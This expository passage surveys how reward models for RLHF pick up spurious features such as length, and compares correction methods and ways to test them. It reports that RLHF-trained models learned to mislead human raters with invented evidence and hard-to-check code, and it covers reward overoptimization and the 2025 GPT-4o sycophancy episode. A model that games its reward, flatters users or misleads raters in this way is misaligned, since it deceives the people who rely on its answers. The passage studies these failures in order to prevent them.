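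- A limited set of features accounts for everything in the text that affects raters.
- Nothing unrecorded influences both which answers a rater sees and which ones that rater likes.
- Every combination of the features can occur in the data.

The condition about unrecorded influences can easily fail when people rate answers to their own questions. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could wrongly predict that everyone who asks such questions wants jargon.

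If two features always occur together, no number of choices can separate their effects. Strong correlations cause a milder form of the same problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model scored answers for truthfulness and for following instructions, among other things. They simulated a rater who gives three times as much weight to following instructions as to truthfulness, and varied how closely the two features were correlated in the training data. They then tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative one:

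| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The gap between the two tests grows from 4.8 to 9.8 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test stays close to 68% throughout, so that test hardly shows the problem. There may be a gap even without any correlation in training, because answers that are better in one respect and worse in the other are harder to rank. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

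In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) found that reliance on spurious features can persist even with unlimited data, although more data would eventually remove it if the model could measure every relevant feature. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but uses a loss similar to a reward model's.

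The earlier example of raters who always choose the more accurate answer, which is the longer one in 90% of pairs, shows how this can happen. Suppose the network, whose estimate of accuracy is right 80% of the time, takes the shorter answer to be the more accurate one. If its errors have nothing to do with length, the longer answer is still the more accurate one with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.69.$$

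The best prediction is therefore that the longer answer will win. A million more pairs of the same kind would make the 69% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't train the network to ignore length.

Even a complete list of the causes of approval would not show which of them are spurious, because that depends on what makes an answer good.

### A proof that a model can recover the good features

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a model can recover the non-spurious factors behind a text. The proof relies on more than choices, so it need not conflict with the limits on what can be learned from choices alone.

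One version of the proof requires a recorded variable that stands for the spurious feature, such as the answer's length. It assumes that hidden factors generate the text in a way that a model could reverse, and that the spurious factors vary enough with length. The model can then recover every factor that is statistically independent of length, though perhaps in a scrambled form that preserves the information. The developer has to decide beforehand that length is spurious, and thoroughness then counts as spurious too if thorough answers tend to be longer.

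The other version needs no such variable but uses several raters. It treats each rater's reward as a weighted sum of the factors that this rater relies on, plus noise. If the answers and the raters' weights vary enough, a model can recover the factors that all the raters share. Two more assumptions turn these shared factors into the good ones:

- Every rater relies on every non-spurious factor.
- No spurious factor influences every rater.

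Suppose one rater of houseplant advice responds to the diagnosis, clarity and length, and another to the diagnosis, clarity and emojis. Keeping only what they share correctly leaves the diagnosis and clarity. If both like length, however, length is mistaken for a good feature. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor common to all raters would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. If a third rater can't tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one, the diagnosis drops out. Adding raters therefore makes it less likely that they all share a bias, but also less likely that they all notice everything that matters.

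The proof and the claim about choices are compatible. Choices alone don't determine which features are spurious, so the proof relies on additional information, which is either a variable that the developer names or the assumption that good features are the ones all raters respond to.

### Training on edited answers

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, adds artificial pairs of answers to the training data. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a question, such as factuality. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the houseplant question, the language model might replace answer A's correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

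Crome also includes pairs that should tie. It attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is of any use, and trains the reward model to score them equally. The loss for such a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Nobody has to list the spurious features, since the two answers differ in whatever ways ordinary answers do. But a reward model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

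Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. For a Bradley–Terry model with 9 billion parameters, overall accuracy rose from 79.1% with ordinary training to 85.5% with Crome, and accuracy on safety questions rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. An earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 83.5% overall but beat Crome on the harder chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%). When the inputs were paraphrased or otherwise changed without altering their meaning, a version of Crome that compares two answers directly still lost about 20% of its accuracy, slightly less than the earlier method's 22%.

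In the paper's theoretical analysis, the error in learning the relevant attributes grows only slowly with the number of spurious ones. The analysis assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a relevant attribute never changes a spurious one. Length violates the second assumption, because a more complete answer is usually longer. The pairs with unrelated questions are partly meant to deal with such cases.

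Ties can also be pairs of equally good answers to the original question that differ in something irrelevant. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studied which of these ties to use. With the loss above, the pressure to bring the two answers' scores together is zero if they are already equal, 0.12 if they differ by 0.5, and 0.38 if they differ by 2. The researchers therefore picked the ties where the existing model's scores differed most.

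In one test, a small language model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the building's age, only correlated with quality. When the researchers reversed those correlations, a model trained with 500 selected ties chose correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a similar test with emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

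The researchers knew which hotel details were irrelevant because they had designed the task. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. A LessWrong discussion of the method, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, acknowledges that training on ties can't make a model's judgment better than the best judgment available for labeling them. If careful reviewers also mistake confidence for accuracy, the ties they label will contain the same mistake.

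### Penalizing scores that vary with a named feature

Developers who already suspect a particular feature can penalize the reward model for depending on it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call this causal reward modeling. For length, they sort answers into groups from short to long and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer}) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(p_m, p_{m'}).$$

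Here $p_m$ is the distribution of scores in group $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ, so the penalty is zero when short and long answers have the same distribution of scores.

This penalty can overcorrect if longer answers really are better. Suppose that 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones win, and that winners score 2 and losers 0. The average score is 1.2 for long answers and 0.8 for short ones, and the penalty pushes these averages together. A conditional version compares long winners only with short winners, and long losers only with short losers. It allows the gap between the averages in this example, but it would also allow the gap if long answers won only because raters are biased toward length.

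To test the method, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. They then trained language models against the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of questions. The basic penalty reduced this share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

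Although the paper describes this as reducing sycophancy, the user's suggested answer was always correct in these prompts, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a link between reward and a set phrase, but not that the model learned to distinguish justified agreement from flattery.

The penalty can also reduce accuracy. In a test on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the conditional version lowered accuracy from 74% to 56% on reviews that mention music, while the basic version raised it to 88%. Both versions raised accuracy on restaurant reviews.

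Here, the developer decides what counts as a ground for approval by naming the irrelevant variable. Wang, Zhao and colleagues write that their method learns "true" causality, and explain in a footnote that "true" refers to what the user believes is true.

### Separating relevant from irrelevant information

Another approach divides the reward model's internal activity into two parts and lets the score depend on only one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do this without naming any spurious feature. Their model, CausalRM, minimizes

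$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{info}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_3 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss, computed from the relevant part alone. $L_{\text{info}}$ limits how much information each part carries, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ makes the two parts together preserve the original activity. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of a second predictor that tries to guess the raters' choices from the irrelevant part. This term has a minus sign, so training removes anything from the irrelevant part that would help the second predictor.

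"Relevant" here means useful for predicting what raters choose. If raters prefer long answers, length is relevant, so the objective pushes information about length out of the irrelevant part, not out of the relevant one. What counts as a ground depends on the raters, including their biases, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the score will ignore a spurious driver of approval.

In experiments, CausalRM was nevertheless less sensitive to such features. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When they later added the phrase to both equally often, an ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the manipulation, while CausalRM's was only 1.7 points lower. The average score CausalRM gave math solutions also hardly changed with their length. Its accuracy on unmanipulated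 dialogue was 72.3%, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary model. Limiting the information may have helped, but the experiments on phrasing and length don't show which part of the objective was responsible.

Ng and colleagues based a similar method on the first version of their proof. This method does need a named spurious variable, and it uses only the part of the representation that is independent of that variable. They trained it on answers in which "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied the correct answer, then varied how often the two went together. In the worst case, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for causal reward modeling, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. This is a clear improvement but still far from reliable. They did not run text experiments with the version that relies on differences between raters.

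### Removing the effect of length

Length is easy to measure, so developers can estimate its effect on the score and remove it. A simple correction subtracts a fixed amount per word, which assumes that each extra word has the same effect. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead let a small network learn the shape of the relationship:

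1. They train an ordinary reward model.
2. They train the small network to predict its scores from length alone.
3. They continue training the reward model on raters' choices, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two networks take turns, so the estimate of the length effect stays current.

The original scores rose steadily up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), then more slowly up to 200, with no clear trend after that. A fixed charge per word would therefore overcorrect the longest answers. The correction changed agreement with raters on HH-RLHF as follows, for a model with 7 billion parameters:

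| Pairs | Ordinary reward model | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.83% | 69.00% |
| Raters chose the longer answer | 80.05% | 71.22% |
| Raters chose the shorter answer | 58.72% | 67.39% |

The corrected model is almost equally accurate on both kinds of pair, but it predicts raters' choices slightly less well overall, as we would expect if those choices depend partly on length.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong goal, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. Correcting too strongly could cause the fault that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models, which often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to avoid this by training on pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths,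 and pairs with similar length but different content. This allows the model to reward additional content without rewarding padding, provided that the edits used to make the pairs change content and length separately.

### Scores and rubrics for separate features

Developers can ask for the grounds of approval directly instead of inferring them from choices. Raters or a language model score each answer for accuracy, clarity and so on, and the reward model learns to predict these scores. A weighted sum of the predicted scores gives the overall score.

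Suppose answer A about the houseplant gets 5 for accuracy, 2 for thoroughness and 4 for clarity, while answer B gets 1, 5 and 5. With equal weights, both average 3.67. If accuracy counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A scores 4 and B scores 3. But if the developer fits the weights to the raters' choices, B must score higher, because six in ten raters chose it. Separate scores show the tradeoff, but someone still has to decide how to weight them.

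The separate scores may also not be independent judgments. Raters who like an answer may rate everything about it more highly, just as students found a warm teacher's accent attractive. The 0.63 correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following scores in UltraFeedback could reflect a similar effect in the language model that gave the scores, or good answers may tend to be good in both respects.

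It also matters that the same answers receive every kind of score. In HH-RLHF, raters judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three designs of reward model that could apply either standard, and tested each standard on the prompts that raters had judged by the other. When the training data included only one kind of judgment for each set, all three were right slightly less than 55% of the time. Accuracy improved as the researchers added judgments of both kinds for both sets.

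Scores on an absolute scale can also supply information that comparisons leave out. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates the average and spread of each answer's reward. Doubling every average and spread leaves all predicted choices unchanged, so choices alone can't determine either. The paper proves that both can be determined from how likely each answer is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds. This information measures how good an answer is by the raters' standard, but doesn't identify their reasons.

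A written rubric breaks the judgment into items that someone can check. For the houseplant question, the items might be whether the answer identifies overwatering, says to let the soil dry and avoids recommending iron. An expert writing the rubric could include the diagnosis even if most raters would miss it, but any feature the rubric omits doesn't affect the score, including dangerous advice that nobody anticipated. Items such as "is thorough" also allow the old bias to persist, since padding can make an answer seem thorough. Tapwal and colleagues' judges became more susceptible to padding when they considered general criteria first.

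Raters can also give reasons for their choices in their own words. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses such reasons to steer a reward model for simulated robot tasks toward the features raters mention. The method still worked well when 75% of the reasons were missing, whereas models trained on choices alone gained little from more choices. However, a robot's task has fewer features than an essay, and a reason can only direct the model to something the rater noticed and reported.

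### Predicting raters or judging answers

When a language model or an expert names the relevant features, the reward model may become better at judging quality but worse at modeling why these raters approve. Suppose answer A has the right diagnosis, and training on edited diagnoses leads a reward model to give A an 80% chance of beating answer B. The model favors the right answer, but only 40% of raters chose A, so its average loss on their choices is 1.05, compared with 0.67 for a model that predicts 40%.

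Agreement with raters is therefore a poor test of whether such training has worked, because a fall in agreement could mean that the model has stopped copying a bias or that it has stopped rewarding something raters were right to value. Checking the diagnoses can distinguish these cases. A developer who needs both kinds of information can keep two reward models, one fitted to the raters' judgments and one to the named features, and examine the answers on which they disagree.

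Which method to use depends mainly on what the developer already knows. Any of these corrections may shift a bias to another feature, so the developer needs to run further tests.

| Method | What it needs | Who decides what counts | Biases it can reach | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answers (Crome) | A language model to name attributes and rewrite answers | The language model | Some that nobody has named | The named attributes are the right ones, and the edits change little else |
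| Selected ties | Pairs of equally good answers | Whoever judges them equal | Any feature that differs within the ties | The answers really are equally good |
| Penalty on a named feature | A measurement of that feature | The developer | The named feature | Score differences linked to the feature are unwarranted |
| Separated representation (CausalRM) | Raters' choices only | The raters | Possibly some unnamed ones, without a guarantee | What predicts approval is worth rewarding |
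| Length correction | The length of each answer | The developer | Length | Quality doesn't depend on length |
| Separate scores | Ratings of each feature for the same answers | Raters or a model for the scores, usually the developer for the weights | Those that don't affect the separate ratings | Raters can judge each feature separately |
| Written rubric | Items for each kind of question | The rubric's author | Features outside the rubric, if the items are specific | The items cover what matters, and the grader applies them correctly |

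## Checking a reward model after answers are optimized against it

A corrected reward model can look unbiased on a test set and still give bad results in use. Test sets contain mostly ordinary answers, but best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favor the highest-scoring answers, which may score well because of the remaining bias. Developers therefore also need to examine the answers that optimization produces.

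### When a biased score slows progress and when it reverses it

Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality $q$ and a bias $b$, which is everything in the score that isn't quality. Suppose also that quality and bias are jointly normal across a language model's answers to a prompt (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two). Both have a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 2 for bias.

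What happens when someone picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers depends on the covariance of quality and bias, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the average quality of the chosen answer is

$$2.51 \times \frac{\text{Cov}(q,\,q+b)}{\text{SD}(q+b)} = 2.51 \times \frac{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Cov}(q,b)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(b)+2\,\text{Cov}(q,b)}}.$$

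If quality and bias are independent, their covariance is zero and the result is $2.51 \times 1/\sqrt{5}$, or 1.12. With a covariance of −1.2, it is $2.51 \times (-0.2)/\sqrt{2.6}$, or −0.31.

| Average change from picking the best of 100 | Independent | Covariance −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | +5.61 | +4.04 |
| Bias | +4.49 | +4.35 |
| Quality | +1.12 | −0.31 |

A score that measured quality perfectly would have raised quality by 2.51, so an independent bias loses more than half of the possible gain, but the chosen answer is still better than average. With a covariance of −1.2, the score rises by 4 points but the answer gets worse.

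Quality falls when the covariance between quality and bias is below −1, the negative of quality's variance here. At −0.5, quality still rises by 0.63. At −1.2, an answer that is one point better has on average 1.2 points less bias, so its score is 0.2 points lower, and selecting for high scores lowers quality. This can happen when a change that adds bias to an answer also makes the answer worse. For example, an answer about a houseplant may sound more certain because it leaves out a warning that the reader needs.

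Reinforcement learning depends on the same covariance. If the distributions are normal, ideal training with penalty strength $\beta$ changes average quality by $\text{Cov}(q,\,q+b)/\beta$.

### Quality that rises and then falls

In this example, quality rises or falls in a straight line as the score goes up, but in real optimization it often rises and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the score lowers true reward.

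In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without paying for large numbers of human ratings. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized answers against a smaller model's score. As they did so, the gold model's score for the answers rose at first and later fell.

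For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score followed the formula

$$R = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $c = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the reward model chooses among about 150 answers, and has dropped to 0.66 at 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

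Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. A stronger KL penalty didn't raise the gold score the language model reached at a given distance from its starting point, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also prove that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because it only slows progress. A fixed negative covariance between quality and bias can't explain it either, since quality would then fall from the start. Their relation probably changes during optimization. Extra length, for instance, may at first come from useful detail and later from padding.

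The gold model is also a reward model, so the experiment measures the gap between two models' scores. It can't detect a gap between what raters approve of and what is good.

Overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse.

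### Gains that come mostly from length

Optimization may improve the measured results for reasons that have little to do with the content of the answers. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models with RLHF on three kinds of task. They grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the score rose within each band. The rest of the gain came from a shift toward longer answers. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length.

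| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins, longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate, so a higher win rate after training is weak evidence that a reward model has captured anything more than length.

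The AI judges that decided these comparisons may favor long answers, but that doesn't explain all of the results. On general questions, answers chosen as the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

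### Answers that mislead raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can raise human approval without improving the answers. The models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. Both tasks have known correct results. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

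People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the text in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program. After the model was trained, the share of answers they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. People accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about stories, up from 41.0%, with one reward model, and 70.2%, up from 46.7%, with the other. For wrong programs, the share they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained model invented evidence from the stories to support its answers, and it wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

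In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. They found that the study's code cut each story, on average about 5,000 tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models didn't see the story at all. Training could therefore do little to make the answers more accurate, but it could still make the arguments more persuasive.

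They repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, gave both models the full story, and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. So the original result seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

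Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original experiment is still good evidence that answers optimized this way can fool people, but it is poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users approved of the update, but it flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later.

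According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. Its account includes no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the new reward contributed. Still, more ratings from the same kind of user would probably not have revealed the problem, because those users seemed to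 like the update.

### Moving a bias instead of removing it

Correcting a known bias can shift the problem to another feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a recent reward model from the Skywork family and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

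They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models with each value. As the penalty increased, the averages changed as follows:

| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

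The penalty worked as intended on length, but the model became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

Without the length penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower anyway. The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the drop in accuracy, because shorter answers may also be less accurate by leaving less room for reasoning.

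A penalty on length could also favor answers that take the user's side. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

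### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and only quality matters. A correction subtracts length from the score. The three features are independent in the test set, so the corrected score has no correlation with length and the correction appears to have worked.

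A developer then trains four different starting models against the corrected score. In their answers, length has different covariances with confidence and quality, while confidence and quality have no covariance with each other. With $\beta = 1$, training changes the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the score. The last three columns compare training on the corrected score with training on the original one:

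| Starting model | Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| X | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confidence |
| Y | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved to confidence |
| Z | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Model Y's longer answers tend to be less confident, so the original reward for length also held confidence down. The covariance between confidence and the original score is $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$, and it rises to 1 when the correction removes the reward for length. Y's longer answers also tend to be slightly better, so the correction lowers quality.

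The test set, the scores and the true quality of the test answers are the same in all four cases. Any test that uses only these must therefore give the same result in each case, although the outcomes differ. Adding more questions or measuring more features doesn't help, because the outcome depends on how features occur together in answers outside the test set.

The published proof uses a positive covariance between length and confidence, so confidence falls instead of rising. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution. This definition is broad because it includes a fall in unjustified confidence, which would be welcome.

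The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that most corrections fail. It also assumes that the test answers differ from those of the starting model. If the test set consists of the starting model's answers and $\beta$ is known, a developer can estimate what training would produce by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers the starting model rarely gives. For example, an answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 samples.

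According to a companion theorem, a developer can identify the outcome from answers by a language model optimized against the original score, answers by one optimized against the corrected score, the true quality of both sets, and a list of features that shouldn't matter. The outcome depends on how average quality and each listed feature change between the two sets. The theorem is nearly true by definition, because the paper defines the outcomes by those changes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure.

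### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported all of this evidence. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the decline appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the corrections. Twelve others reported better answers after optimization but didn't measure the other features that might have changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of optimized answers. Many of these corrections may work, but the published results don't show that they removed a bias rather than shifting it to another feature.

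The retest applied two corrections to five reward models and used best-of-n selection. Huang and colleagues' correction fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it, while the one by Fein and colleagues subtracts a direction from the network's internal activity. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Huang and colleagues' method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

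That correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models ended up scoring shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the one they started with. On school math problems, all five ended up scoring longer answers higher.

For example, suppose a factual question has answers of 20 and 40 words that both score 1, and a request for advice has answers of 200 and 220 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.011 points per word. Subtracting that trend removes the overall correlation between length and score, but it makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.22 points lower than the shorter one.

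The effect on quality was mixed. The AlpacaEval win rate fell in two of the retests and rose in two others, and math accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points in one retest. Fein and colleagues' correction still improved results for four of the five reward models. The low pooled correlation did not predict which corrections would help.

### A procedure for testing a correction

These results suggest the following procedure, which is based largely on Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations:

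1. **Optimize against both scores.** Use the original score and the corrected one, with the same starting model and prompts. Best-of-n selection is the simplest way, but if the developer plans to use reinforcement learning, a short training run is a closer test. Increasing the amount of optimization in steps can reveal a point after which quality falls.
2. **Track length, confidence and agreement together.** Compare their averages in the two sets of optimized answers, including the features that the correction was not meant to change. For length, also check the correlation with the score within each prompt.
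3. **Measure correctness independently.** The reward model can't do this, and neither can an AI judge that applies the same standard. Open-ended questions with known answers are useful, since the multiple-choice test missed the loss of accuracy in the length experiment. For houseplant advice, an expert could check the diagnoses.
4. **Repeat with a second starting model from a different family.** The same correction may remove a bias in one model's answers and move it in another's.

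The developer should also report how widely the scores vary before and after the correction. If a correction halves every difference between scores, reinforcement learning behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled, although the ranking of answers stays the same. A change in the answers may then come from weaker optimization rather than from removing a bias.

If quality falls, the developer can try removing only part of the feature's contribution, such as a quarter or a half. If one of these settings improves the answers, the full correction went too far. If every setting makes the answers worse, the correction has probably removed something useful, such as the detail that comes with length.

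Detecting small differences takes many answers. With 1,000 questions per model and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about ±4 percentage points if each model answers a separate set of questions. Tracking many features also creates false alarms. If 20 features are unchanged and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about one will appear to have changed.

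The procedure can't rule out changes in features that nobody measures. Lamparth and colleagues say a good result supports only the claim of "no substitution within the measured panel". An average can also stay the same while individual answers change, for example if a model becomes overconfident about rare plants and too cautious about common ones. Reading a sample of the optimized answers can suggest what else to measure, as the testers' unease about GPT-4o might have.
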